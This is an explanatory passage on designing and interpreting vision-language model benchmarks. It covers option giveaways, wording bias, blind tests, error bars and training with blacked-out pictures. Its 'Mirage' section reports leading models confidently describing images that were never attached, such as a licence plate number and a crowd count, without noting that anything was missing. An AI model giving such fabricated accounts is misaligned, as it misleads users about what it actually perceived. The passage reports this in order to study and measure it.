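These models differ in their hit rate, which is the share of pictures with a target in which the model reports it, and their false-alarm rate, which is the share of pictures without a target in which the model reports one anyway. The first, more cautious model has a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 0%, while the second has 75% and 25%. Accuracy also depends on the mix of pictures. If 80% of them contained a real apple, the first model would score 60% and the second would still score 75%.

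*Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition* (Khemlani, Tran and colleagues, 2025) reports a bias in the opposite direction. Its benchmark, TableTest, uses rendered pictures of everyday objects side by side on a table. Three small models judged statements such as "the lamp is to the left of the banana", and correctly judged 88% of the true statements and 66% of the false ones. InstructBLIP correctly judged 73% of the true ones and 23% of the false ones. Its overall accuracy was about 50% because it tended to answer "true" whatever the picture showed.

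### Different wordings of the same question

TableTest has 64 objects and a picture of every ordered pair, which makes 64 × 63 = 4,032 pictures. All three models could name at least 96% of the objects when the objects were shown one at a time, so the models should have had little trouble recognising them in pairs. Khemlani and colleagues asked about left and right in eight ways, including true/false statements, choices between four sentences, and sentences with blanks to fill in.

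Llama 3.2 was right 98% of the time when asked whether one object was to the left or right of another, but only 26% of the time when it had to complete "The [blank] is to the left of the [blank]". Unusual object names can't explain much of the gap, because the scoring accepted alternatives that a model used regularly, such as "cup" for a mug. The team also replaced the pictures with short descriptions of the same scenes. Llama 3.2 then filled in both blanks correctly 96% of the time, so it could do the task when it didn't have to get the positions from a picture.

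Even small changes to a question affected the scores. These are the average scores of the three models on four versions of one question, for a picture with, say, a lamp on the left and a banana on the right.

| Question | Right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is the lamp to the left of or to the right of the banana? | Left | 89% |
| Is the lamp to the right of or to the left of the banana? | Left | 66% |
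| Is the banana to the left of or to the right of the lamp? | Right | 70% |
| Is the banana to the right of or to the left of the lamp? | Right | 88% |

Two of the three models did better when the question mentioned the correct answer first. Comparing only "left or right" with "right or left" would miss this, since each order averages just under 80% across the two objects. To test whether the models favoured the first relation they read, the team added "inside of" at the beginning or end of the list. Accuracy was slightly higher with the irrelevant relation at the beginning, the opposite of what such a preference would produce, so the cause remains unclear. The third model, Llama 3.2, did well on all four versions.

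Averaging over wordings can also make a bias look like guessing. When InstructBLIP had to fill in "left" or "right" in a sentence about the two objects in an image, it was correct 92% of the time if the sentence named the left-hand object first and 12% of the time if the order was reversed. Its overall score was 52% because it strongly preferred "left".

These models are old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording. But this is easy to check, because a program that generates questions from a scene specification can produce several versions of each. The builder should report the score for each version as well as the average. In the apple scene, "How many of the apples are real?" and "How many of the apples are not wax?" should both get the answer 3.

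### How RAVEN's wrong options gave the answer away

Wrong options can reveal the right one even if each looks reasonable. The best-known case is RAVEN, a set of 70,000 computer-generated puzzles that Chi Zhang, Feng Gao and colleagues released in 2019. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of shapes with the last cell missing. The shapes follow rules, such as getting larger from left to right, and the model chooses the missing cell from eight options.

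The program made each of the seven wrong options by changing one attribute of the right one. Suppose the right answer is a medium grey triangle. Two wrong options change its shape, two change its size and three change its colour. Six of the eight options are then triangles, six are medium and five are grey. A model can therefore find the right answer without looking at the grid, by choosing the most common value of each attribute.

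*Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models could learn this shortcut by training them on the eight options without the grid. A model called CoPINet chose the right option 94.2% of the time, and ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, did so 71.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

Their repaired version, I-RAVEN, builds the options by repeated doubling. The program starts with the right option and adds a copy with one attribute changed, such as a medium grey square. It then copies both with a second attribute changed, and all four with a third. The eight options cover every combination of triangle or square, medium or large, and grey or black. Each value appears in four of them, so the most common value no longer identifies the answer. Without the grid, CoPINet's accuracy fell to 14.2% and ResNet's to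 12.2%. Even with the grid, CoPINet fell from 91.4% on RAVEN to 46.1% on I-RAVEN, so its earlier success probably depended heavily on the shortcut.

An apple benchmark could easily repeat this mistake. If the right description is "3 real and 2 wax apples", a builder might offer "5 real and 2 wax", "3 real and 4 wax" and "1 real and 2 wax" as wrong options. The most common counts, 3 real and 2 wax, are again the right ones. Following I-RAVEN, the builder would combine 3 or 5 real apples with 2 or 4 wax ones, which gives four options in which each count appears twice.

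The number options from the first apple example (3, 5, 9 and 10) have a different flaw. Each wrong option comes from counting something in addition to the real apples, so the right answer is always the smallest. The builder also needs to include wrong options below the right answer, such as 2 for a model that misses an apple, and to vary how many there are. If there were always exactly one, a model could learn to choose the second smallest number.

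### When the wrong captions sound wrong

Captions are harder to balance because a sentence can be true to the picture but odd as English, or the reverse. Many tests give a model a photograph and have it choose between the real caption and a wrong one. Early test builders made the wrong captions by replacing or swapping words in the real ones, which produced sentences such as "The grass is eating the horse."

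In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried two programs that read only the captions, one rating how plausible a sentence was and the other its grammar. On nine of ten existing tasks, choosing the caption with the higher rating did better than any of the 17 versions of CLIP they tested.

They built their own benchmark, SugarCrepe, to fix this. They asked ChatGPT to write wrong captions that were fluent and made sense, and people removed any that fit the photograph. The team then used the two rating programs to balance the set. For example, if 300 real captions outscored their wrong counterparts by a certain margin and only 100 scored lower by the same margin, the team kept 100 of each. Both programs then scored about 50%.

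Much of the apparent progress from a popular training method, which teaches CLIP to reject wrong captions, came from learning to spot badly made captions. When the test captions had one word replaced by rule, the method raised accuracy from 77.1% to 94.5%, close to the human score. On SugarCrepe's better-made replacements, it raised accuracy only from 84.8% to 88.3%.

The two programs' scores of 50% were weak evidence that SugarCrepe was free of giveaways, because the team had selected the captions to produce that result. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) tested SugarCrepe with other models that couldn't see the photographs.

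| Model | Sees the photograph | Average score on SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar model used for the balancing | No | 52.7% |
| Two related text models | No | 67.8% and 68.5% |
| Flan-T5 XL, a general language model | No | 79.5% |
| Captioning model given no image | No | 82.4% |
| CLIP | Yes | 72.9% |

Length was one giveaway, because some of the wrong captions are the real caption with something added, such as "and a trash can". A language model usually assigns a lower probability to a longer sentence, since each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below one. Llama 2 could therefore pick out the real caption over 90% of the time in these cases by choosing the more probable one.

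The captioning model with the best text-only result had trained on captions from COCO, which supplied SugarCrepe's real captions, so it may have learned their style. CLIP also beat it by 90.9% to 71.6% when the wrong caption replaced one object with another, so the photographs clearly helped there. Still, the results show that balancing a set against two programs doesn't protect it from a third. Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking right and wrong captions from the same source instead of relying on a filter.

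A synthetic benchmark can use each caption equally often as a right answer and a wrong one, so that the text alone gives no clue to which caption is right. For example, "three real apples and two wax apples" is right for one scene and wrong for another in which the numbers are reversed.

### Wrong options that are too easy

Wrong options can also be so implausible that the model hardly needs to look closely at the image. Kisel and colleagues tested GPT-4o on one ImageNet photograph from each of 625 classes and changed only the list of options.

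| Options offered with the labelled class | Accuracy against the original labels |
|---|---|
| Three random classes | 99.6% |
| Three classes that an image classifier often confuses with it | 90.7% |
| All 999 other classes | 74.7% |

Guessing scores 25% whether the three wrong options are random or similar to the right answer, so the nine-point drop between the first two rows comes only from the choice of options. A model can often reject random options by telling a dog from a teapot, but similar options may require it to tell two breeds of dog apart.

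Random options also hid mistakes in the labels, because a wrong label is still the most sensible choice when the other options are absurd. When the team relabelled the photographs, they replaced the original label on 55 of them. GPT-4o must have chosen the original label for nearly all of these, since its answers differed from only two or three labels in the whole set.

Each wrong option should match a mistake that a model might make, and it should resemble the right answer in features irrelevant to the question, such as length. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) varied the length of the options in questions about bird photographs. One model, LaViDa-L, was right 96.6% of the time when the right option was longer than the others and 11.5% when it was shorter. With options of equal length, it scored about 48%.

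The order of the options seems to matter less, at least in some recent tests. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* found that shuffling them had little effect on accuracy. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) reordered the options in six cases where a smaller model had beaten a larger one, and the smaller model stayed ahead every time, though by varying amounts. Individual answers can still change with the order even when average accuracy doesn't. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) treats accuracy and sensitivity to order as separate properties of a model, and a builder can measure both by asking each question with the options in several orders.

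### Keeping the answers balanced

If filtering removes more scenes with some answers than with others, a model that always gives the same answer can score higher. Suppose a builder plans 200 scenes with one to five real apples, 40 for each count. The visibility rules reject some of the crowded scenes, and the builder doesn't replace them, which leaves 40, 40, 40, 30 and 20 scenes for the counts from one to five. A model that always answers "1" is now right on 40 of 170 scenes, so its score rises from 20% to 23.5%.

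If replacing the rejected scenes is impractical, the builder can calculate the accuracy for each count separately and average the five results. The constant guess then scores 100% on one count and 0% on the other four, so its average is back to 20%. This average is less precise because the 20 scenes with five apples affect it as much as the 40 scenes with one.

The answers also have to be balanced within each kind of scene. Suppose half the scenes in a yes/no set contain wax apples and half contain knitted ones. If the right answer is "no" in 80% of the wax scenes and 20% of the knitted ones, the set is balanced overall. But a model that answers "no" whenever it sees a wax apple and "yes" whenever it sees a knitted one scores 80% without looking for a real apple.

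### Scoring several answers together

Guessing succeeds much less often when a test requires several related answers to be right at once. *NaturalBench* (2024) pairs two photographs with two questions whose answers differ between the photographs. Its strictest measure, group accuracy, requires all four answers to be right, as *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2024) explains. With yes/no questions, random guessing gets 0.5⁴ = 6.25% of groups right, compared with 50% of single answers. A model that always answers "yes" gets half the answers right but no complete groups.

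This scoring also lowers the scores of good models. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly, with independent errors, gets every answer right in only about 66% of the groups, so group scores are not comparable with ordinary accuracy.

Pairs are most informative when the two pictures differ in only one detail. Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues (2024), in *VisMin*, made 2,084 such pairs, each with a caption for either picture. The difference is an object, an attribute, a number or a spatial relation. Image models produced the edits, a program discarded 75% of the results, and people checked the rest for naturalness and unintended changes. The benchmark has three scores:

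- **Text score:** the model chooses the right caption for both pictures.
- **Image score:** the model chooses the right picture for both captions.
- **Group score:** the model does both.

The chance level depends on how the model answers. CLIP rates how well the picture and caption match in each of the four combinations. For a full group score, both correct combinations must rate higher than both incorrect ones. If the ratings were random, this would happen one time in six, or 16.67%. A chat model that answers the four questions separately would get all four right by guessing only 6.25% of the time. VisMin gives 16.67% as the chance level for both kinds of model, which makes some chat models look closer to guessing than they are.

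Scores far below chance usually mean that the model gives the same answer to both halves of a pair. On spatial relations, a large version of CLIP had a text score of 9%, where chance is 25%. It must have chosen the same caption for both pictures most of the time, which suggests that it rated one caption higher whatever the picture showed. A single score would have hidden the gap in GPT-4o's results on these pairs, where it chose the right caption for both pictures 89% of the time but the right picture for both captions only 50% of the time.

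In VisMin's counting pairs, the edited picture always has fewer objects because the editing program only removes them. A model that detected traces of editing could use them to match the pictures to the captions, though there is no evidence that the tested models did this. Rendering both pictures from scratch avoids the risk.

Joint scores can also combine abilities that are better measured separately. In *MinCU* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), models must describe the one change between two pictures, name the changed object and draw a box around it in both. An answer counts only if the name is right, the description is close enough to the expected one, and the boxes overlap the expected ones well. On this combined measure, GPT 5.4 scored 19.6 out of 100 and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B scored 50.7. GPT 5.4's descriptions were slightly closer to the expected ones, but its boxes overlapped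 the right regions much less, which probably explains most of its low score. The combined score would therefore mislead someone who only wanted to know whether a model could see the change.

### Checking that the model saw the object

When a model fails a difficult question, easier questions about the same picture can help explain why. *VLind-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to test whether models rely on what they know about the world instead of the picture. One item shows the Statue of Liberty holding a sword instead of a torch. The model takes four tests, and to pass each one it must correctly judge both a true and a false statement.

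| What the test checks | What the model receives | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | An ordinary picture | The statue is holding a torch / a sword |
| Object recognition | The altered picture | The picture contains the statue / an umbrella |
| Willingness to contradict general knowledge | The altered picture and a description of it | The statue is holding a sword / a torch |
| Reliance on the picture | The altered picture alone | The statue is holding a sword / a torch |

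The last test counts only if the model passes the other three. Without this condition, LLaVA-1.5 13B and InstructBLIP 7B did about equally badly, scoring 20.9% and 21.0%. With it, LLaVA scored 42.0% and InstructBLIP 14.6%. So LLaVA did much better on items where it had passed the easier tests, while many of InstructBLIP's successes came on items where it had failed at least one of them, and may have been lucky.

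However, the two models' final scores come from different items. LLaVA passed both the knowledge and description tests on about 24% of the items and InstructBLIP on about 17%, and the recognition test could reduce these shares further. One model's remaining items may be easier than the other's. A fairer comparison would also report both models' scores on the items where both passed all three tests.

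The recognition test is also too easy for its purpose. A model can recognize that the picture contains the Statue of Liberty and no umbrella even if it can't make out the sword. In the apple scene, "Is there a pear on the table?" would be just as weak. A better prerequisite is "Does any apple on this table have a visible seam?", asked about some scenes where the answer is "no". If a model passes this test but still counts five real apples, the error is less likely to come from failing to see the seam.

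### How precise the score is

A score based on a limited number of questions is only an estimate of how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a margin of error with it. For a proportion *p* of right answers to *n* independent questions, the 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A model that answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly has a margin of about 2.5 percentage points either way.

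Questions about the same scene are not independent, though. If a shadow hides the seam on a wax apple, the model may get several questions about that scene wrong for the same reason. Suppose the 1,000 questions cover 100 scenes, with ten questions each, and the results within a scene have a correlation of 0.3. The set is then worth only this many independent questions:

1,000 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3) = 1,000 / 3.7 ≈ 270

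The margin grows from about 2.5 to 4.8 points. Miller found a larger effect on a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct margin was three times the simple one.

Writing more questions about the same scenes hardly helps, because at this correlation 100 scenes can never be worth more than 100 / 0.3 ≈ 333 independent questions. Since a renderer can produce new scenes easily, it is better to make 1,000 scenes and ask one question about each.

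When two models answer the same questions, the margin of error on the difference between their scores can be smaller, because both tend to miss the same ones. Suppose each model scores around 80% on 1,000 independent questions. If the builder treats the two sets of results as unrelated, the margin is about 3.5 points. If the results have a correlation of 0.5 and the builder compares them question by question, the margin falls to about 2.5 points, and a three-point lead would then be outside it.

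The margin also has to cover the right source of uncertainty. Kisel and colleagues give GPT-4o's score of 90.7% with confusable options a margin of only 0.2 points. That margin appears to come from repeated runs with the options in different orders, and it describes how stable the score is on these photographs. The formula above gives a margin of about 2.3 points for a sample of 625 photographs, which better indicates how well the score is likely to hold for others.

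The simple formula is unreliable on small sets, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model answers correctly on all 25 pictures in one cell of the apple design, the formula gives a zero margin of error. An exact calculation shows that the model's true accuracy could still be as low as about 86%.

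## Questions that can be answered without the image

The text-only models in the previous section found the right options because of how people had written the wrong ones. Even with well-made options, or none at all, a question can reveal its answer. Builders usually check for this with a blind test: they remove the images, run the benchmark again and compare the score with chance. The test takes little work, but its result depends on the wording of the prompt, and a score near chance doesn't guarantee that the questions require the image.

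### Two reasons a blind model succeeds

A model can estimate a refrigerator's height without a picture because most refrigerators are about equally tall. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this use of world knowledge from the use of patterns in the benchmark. If most counting questions in a benchmark have the answer 2, a model that has learned this pattern can reply "2" every time and usually be right, even though its knowledge of the world gives it no reason to choose 2.

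Models that are not shown the images still do well on many popular benchmarks. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five lightweight models only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks, with eight attempts at each question. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which asks college-level questions about pictures from many subjects. Yuan and colleagues then dropped every question with an average accuracy above 50% without the images, or above 80% for yes/no questions, which removed 9,465 questions (40.7%). Two further filters removed questions that were too easy or faulty, and only 15.7% of MMMU remained after all three.

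Comparing models of different sizes can help separate knowledge from regularities, which these figures don't do. Brown and colleagues compared three sizes of one VLM and found that larger versions had higher blind scores on MMMU. Larger language models store more facts, so knowledge probably explains the increase. On VSI-Bench, whose questions are about rooms shown in videos, blind scores stayed about the same across sizes.

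VSI-Bench is relevant to synthetic benchmarks because, although its videos show real indoor spaces, a program wrote nearly all of its questions, using object counts, positions and sizes from 3D scans of the rooms. Such programs tend to create regularities because they repeat the same question with different nouns. A model then only needs to learn which answer usually goes with each noun. Training questions from the same program will have the same regularities, so a model can learn them without seeing the test.

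### The Test-set Stress-Test

An ordinary blind test only measures what a model can already do without the image. To find out what a model could learn to do, Brown and colleagues train one on the test questions themselves. Their Test-set Stress-Test has five steps:

1. Remove the images and divide the questions at random into five parts.
2. Train a text-only language model on the questions and right answers in four of the parts.
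3. Score the model on the fifth part.
4. Start again with a fresh copy of the model and a different part held back, until every part has had its turn, then average the scores.
5. Subtract the score that the same model gets without any training.

The model never trains on the questions it has to answer, so it can't memorise their answers. Any gain must come from something those questions share with the training questions, which may include the answer format.

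Suppose a version of the apple benchmark has 1,000 questions, 250 each about the number of real apples, wax apples, balls and pears. The numbers of apples and balls vary evenly from one to five, but every scene has exactly one pear, because the builder thought of it only as a distractor. An untrained model that guesses from one to five scores 20%. After training, it answers "1" to every question about pears and still guesses on the rest, so it scores (100 + 20 + 20 + 20) / 4 = 40%. The test also gives a separate score for each type of question, so the builder would see that only the pear score rose. The builder can fix the problem by varying the number of pears and running the test again.

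Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B, a fairly small language model. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability the model gives to the right option. For numerical questions, a close answer earns partial credit.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
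| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with large gains, VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, both use question templates. MMMU does not, and training produced no gain on it, although GPT-4o answers 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. MMMU's weakness therefore seems to be mostly that models already know the answers. However, Qwen2-7B does gain 5.4 points on MMMU if the score is the share of right answers instead of the average probability. The gains are calculated from unrounded scores.

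MMStar serves as a control, because its builders selected questions that need the image. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, both close to the 25 expected from guessing among four options. An ordinary blind test, which skips the training, would have rated them equally safe. Training then raised the score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a benchmark about long videos from a wearer's point of view, concludes from an ordinary blind test that very little information leaks from its questions, because a text-only model scored 23.8% where guessing gives 25%. That may be true, but the test is not enough to show it, since VSI-Bench would have passed too.

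The gains are approximate. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often began its answer with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues gave those answers the score expected from random guessing. Counting them as wrong would raise the gain to 18.4 points, but the extra points would mostly reflect the model learning the answer format. Several questions can also be about the same room, so the model may learn about a room from one part of the data and use that knowledge in another. Keeping each room's questions in the same part lowered the gain on VSI-Bench slightly, from 17.9 to 17.0 points. Builders who write several questions per scene should also keep each scene's questions together.

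### What the trained model learned

The answer to more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions is 2, a larger share than Goyal and colleagues found in questions about photographs. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, always choosing the books would give the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them (94%). A bookcase is never the right answer in the 42 questions that mention one.

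Questions about size are harder to classify. VSI-Bench includes questions about the longest dimension of various objects. Its dishwashers average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, while its ceiling lights average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm, so they are much harder to guess. Brown and colleagues trained a simpler statistical model, a random forest, on features such as the average size of each kind of object in the parts of the benchmark used for training. It scored 61.4% on these questions, compared with 29.9% for a baseline that uses only the most frequent answers.

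The size of a dishwasher is both a regularity in the test and a fact about the world. A model that knows little about kitchens can learn it from the other questions, while a stronger model may already know it. The gain from training therefore depends partly on what the model already knew, so it only partly separates blind success due to regularities in the test from blind success due to knowledge of the world.

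A builder who renders scenes can fix both problems by making dishwashers in many sizes, or at least by asking about objects whose size the viewer can't predict. Builders who use real rooms have less choice, because they are limited to the objects people already own.

### Removing the questions that give themselves away

If the pictures already exist, the builder can delete the questions that a blind model can easily answer. The blind score will then fall, but this proves little because the builder deleted those questions to lower it. Brown and colleagues therefore looked at the difference between a model's scores with and without the video, and compared their deletions with random ones.

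Training the VLM LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions about other rooms, made with VSI-Bench's templates, raised its score by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 points without it. Nearly all of the apparent progress therefore didn't require the video.

| Version of VSI-Bench | With video | Without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,130 questions | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| 54% removed at random | – | – | 12.4 |
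| 54% removed by an automatic method | – | – | 14.1–14.7 |
| 54% removed by hand-written rules | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

The hand-written rules used statistics such as how close an object's size was to the average for its kind. They produced VSI-Bench-Debiased, which widened the difference by 4.3 points, while removing questions at random left it unchanged. The automatic method used the random forest to rank the questions within each type by how predictable they were, then removed the most predictable ones in batches. It ranked the remaining questions again after each batch, because deleting some questions can make others easier or harder to predict.

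The improvement was large for only two of the seven models tested, the ones with the highest blind scores. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the difference shrank by 0.5 points. This makes sense because deleting questions that can be guessed from a pattern has little effect on a model that hasn't learned the pattern.

Deletion also changed what the benchmark covers. The rules removed 324 of the 378 medium-difficulty questions about relative direction, but only five of the 217 easy ones. An average over the remaining 2,362 questions therefore gives the easy questions about direction far more weight than the medium ones. Brown and colleagues release the reduced set as a separate benchmark rather than a replacement for VSI-Bench. They did not repeat the stress test on the remaining questions, so these may contain new patterns.

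There is also no single correct list of questions to delete. The language model and the random forest produced lists with only 68 questions in common out of 1,132. The scoring methods and list lengths differed, but the small overlap still suggests that a high score for a single question is weak evidence for deleting it. Patterns across many questions, such as the constant number of pears, are more reliable evidence of a problem, and a builder with a renderer can fix them by making new scenes instead of deleting old ones.

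### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when asked about an image that isn't attached. They used 200 questions about images that did not exist, in 20 categories from chest X-rays to newspapers. Leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the images over 60% of the time on average, without expressing doubt or mentioning that anything was missing. For example, Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a Texas number plate and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd.

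Later tests suggest the problem persisted. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found rates of 57.3% to 75.0% in 14 models when they lacked relevant visual evidence.

Most of these invented answers would be wrong, but the same behaviour on a benchmark can earn a lot of points. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six well-known benchmarks with and without the images. They report what they call a mirage score:

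mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. However, this measure, the mirage score, counts lucky guesses. It divides accuracy without images by accuracy with them, so a model that scores 70% on yes/no questions with images and 50% without them has a mirage score of 71%, even if it answers at random when it has no image.

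Adding more answer options reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images with up to five options, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without. Its mirage score, the ratio of the second figure to the first, is 71%. If every question has five options, guessing gives 20%, and the model kept (43.8 − 20) / (61.5 − 20) = 57% of its advantage over guessing without the images.

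Asadi and colleagues also found that Gemini 3 Pro did better on two medical benchmarks when the prompt named the dataset. They suggest that the model had learned the datasets' patterns in training, perhaps from test questions that had leaked onto the web. Their main experiments named the dataset in every prompt, with and without images, which may have raised the scores they report. A new synthetic benchmark doesn't have this problem until people publish its questions, and even then testers can easily leave its name out of the prompt.

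A model can outscore people who see the images just by learning patterns in the dataset. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions from ReXVQA, without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed all the leading VLMs and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The radiologists presumably knew much more about X-rays, but they hadn't studied 100,000 of the benchmark's questions.

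### How the prompt changes a blind score

How a model responds to a missing image depends partly on the prompt. Asadi and colleagues compared two versions of the blind test with GPT-5.1. One left out the image, and the other also told the model that the image was missing and that it should guess. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when the model was told. They suspect that a model that acts as if it can see an image draws on patterns it doesn't use when deliberately guessing. Whatever the reason, a benchmark builder who only runs the version that tells the model may underestimate how well the questions can be answered without the image.

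Allowing a model to decline can greatly lower its score on a test without the image. *CausalSpatial* (2026) tested models with only the answer options, or with a general template in place of the specific question. The models chose "Not Sure" 65–97% of the time and scored well below chance. The paper takes this as evidence that the options and templates contain little that a model can exploit. But a model that declines to answer hasn't shown whether it could have guessed correctly. The builder should run the test again without the "Not Sure" option, or at least report accuracy on the questions the model did answer.

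Models sometimes invent answers even when they can decline. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026) replaced pictures with a blank grey image and added the option "Cannot determine from the image". When asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, a model reasoning step by step made up positions for both and relied on the idea that caves are usually below trees.

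A model can easily recognise a blank image as a trick. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained models to refuse when the image doesn't support an answer. The trained models stopped answering questions about blank images, but still answered some when the correct image was swapped for another of the same kind, such as a different medical scan. A model that refuses every blank image may therefore still pay little attention to the contents of a real one.

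A similar check for the apple benchmark pairs each question with the picture from another, randomly chosen scene and keeps the original expected answer. With five equally common counts, a model should then be right about 20% of the time. A much higher score would mean that the model can infer the answer from something other than the picture.

### A low blind score on human-written questions

Questions that people write one at a time are less likely to share a pattern. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had annotators write 522 questions about photographs and videos, such as whether a car would fit between two others. The answers are free text rather than multiple choice. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them, while people scored 93.1%.

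The blind run is more informative than most because Guo and colleagues tried each question three times. The model got 67 questions right at least once but only four right every time. Most of its successes look like luck, since they were on questions with two possible answers, such as whether one boat passed in front of or behind another. But a few questions contained real clues. One was about what had created the "muddy channel" that rescue workers were clearing, and the blind model correctly suggested a flash flood.

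The 6.6% is probably a little low, because the blind prompt instructed the model to admit when it lacked information and not to guess. If the prompt had required an answer, the model would have guessed correctly on more of the two-way questions. But with free-text answers and no templates, the instruction not to guess probably explains at most a small part of the 47-point difference.

Repeated attempts also matter when researchers use a blind test to choose which questions to keep. Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA. If the models had guessed independently among five options, lucky guesses would have removed 1 − 0.8³ = 49%. Yuan and colleagues reduced the risk of removing questions because of lucky guesses by averaging 40 attempts per question,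 eight from each of five models.

The removal rule also makes the remaining questions misleadingly hard for those three models. With the images restored, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, below the 20% expected from guessing. The rule had kept only questions that the model answered wrongly without the image, so whenever it gave the same answer with the image, it was wrong again. The low score therefore doesn't mean that the images made it worse. Asadi and colleagues advise against treating these scores as absolute measures or comparing them with the scores of models that weren't used in the filtering.

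### Training with the pictures blacked out

Blind success also makes progress harder to interpret, because a model may improve after training on pictures and questions without learning to see better. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeePhys Pro*, tested whether such improvement reflects better seeing, using physics problems. Each problem in their benchmark has four versions. Level 1 describes everything in text, and later levels move more of the information into a picture, until at level 4 the whole problem is in the picture.

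Researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its final answer to a problem was right. The roughly 8,000 training problems were separate from the test, and an AI model had selected them because they seemed to require their pictures. The researchers ran the training twice, once with the original pictures and once with a black rectangle in place of each one. They tested the model on normal pictures after both runs.

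| Test version | Before training | Trained with pictures | Trained with black rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, all in text | 9.9% | 18.3% | 20.9% |
| Level 4, all in the picture | 6.4% | 10.8% | 13.0% |

Training with black rectangles instead of the real pictures worked at least as well, even for problems that the model had to read from a picture at test time. On some of the other benchmarks, the real pictures gave a clear advantage.

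Xiang and colleagues' explanation for this is that a model can't calculate the current in a circuit it can't see, but thousands of such problems can still teach it which formulas tend to come up, how large the answers usually are and how to set out a calculation. When the team also deleted all the text from the training problems, the gains nearly vanished, which supports this explanation. Learning the answer format doesn't fully explain the gains, because one model kept improving on two mathematics benchmarks after it had mostly mastered the format.

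Some of this learning is legitimate. A model that picks the right formula more often is better at physics, and level 1 doesn't require any vision. But it would be a mistake to describe the improvement at level 4 as better vision. If the model had become better at reading diagrams, its level 4 score should have moved closer to its level 1 score, but the gap grew from 3.5 points to 7.5 after training with real pictures and to 7.9 after training with black rectangles. A developer who reports a higher score after training a model on synthetic apple scenes should therefore repeat the training with the pictures blacked out.

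### How to read the difference between the two scores

Subtracting the blind score from the normal one gives a rough idea of how much the image helps, but it hides some detail. If a model answers 100 apple questions twice and gets 80 right with the pictures and 30 without, the difference is 50 percentage points.

| | Right without picture | Wrong without picture |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with picture** | 20 | 60 |
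| **Wrong with picture** | 10 | 10 |

The model scored 50 points higher with the pictures because it corrected 60 wrong answers but missed 10 questions it had answered correctly without them. If it was guessing without the pictures, those 10 correct answers may have been luck. If it gives the same answers without the pictures on every attempt, something in the pictures is misleading it.

The 20 questions in the top left corner are ambiguous, because the model may have counted the apples properly and reached an answer it could also have guessed, or it may have ignored the pictures. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such "mirage" answers inside two models that had been given the images. They had to label the training examples by comparing responses with and without the image, and they acknowledge that this is only indirect evidence, because nobody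 can tell from an answer alone whether the model used the image. They also suspect that there are two kinds of blind answer, one based directly on patterns in the text and one for which the model forms something like an imagined picture. If so, cleaning up the questions would only help with the first kind.

Equal differences can also mean different things. If one benchmark's scores are 40% blind and 60% with images, and another's are 75% and 95%, both have a difference of 20 points. But on the second benchmark, the blind model left only 25% of the questions to gain, and the images made up most of that. A simple adjustment is to divide by the room that was left:

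share gained = (score with images − blind score) / (100 − blind score)

The formula gives 20 / 60 = 33% for the first benchmark, 20 / 25 = 80% for the second, and about 50% for GPT-6 Astra on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. It assumes that a perfect score is possible, so the result will be too low if some questions are faulty.

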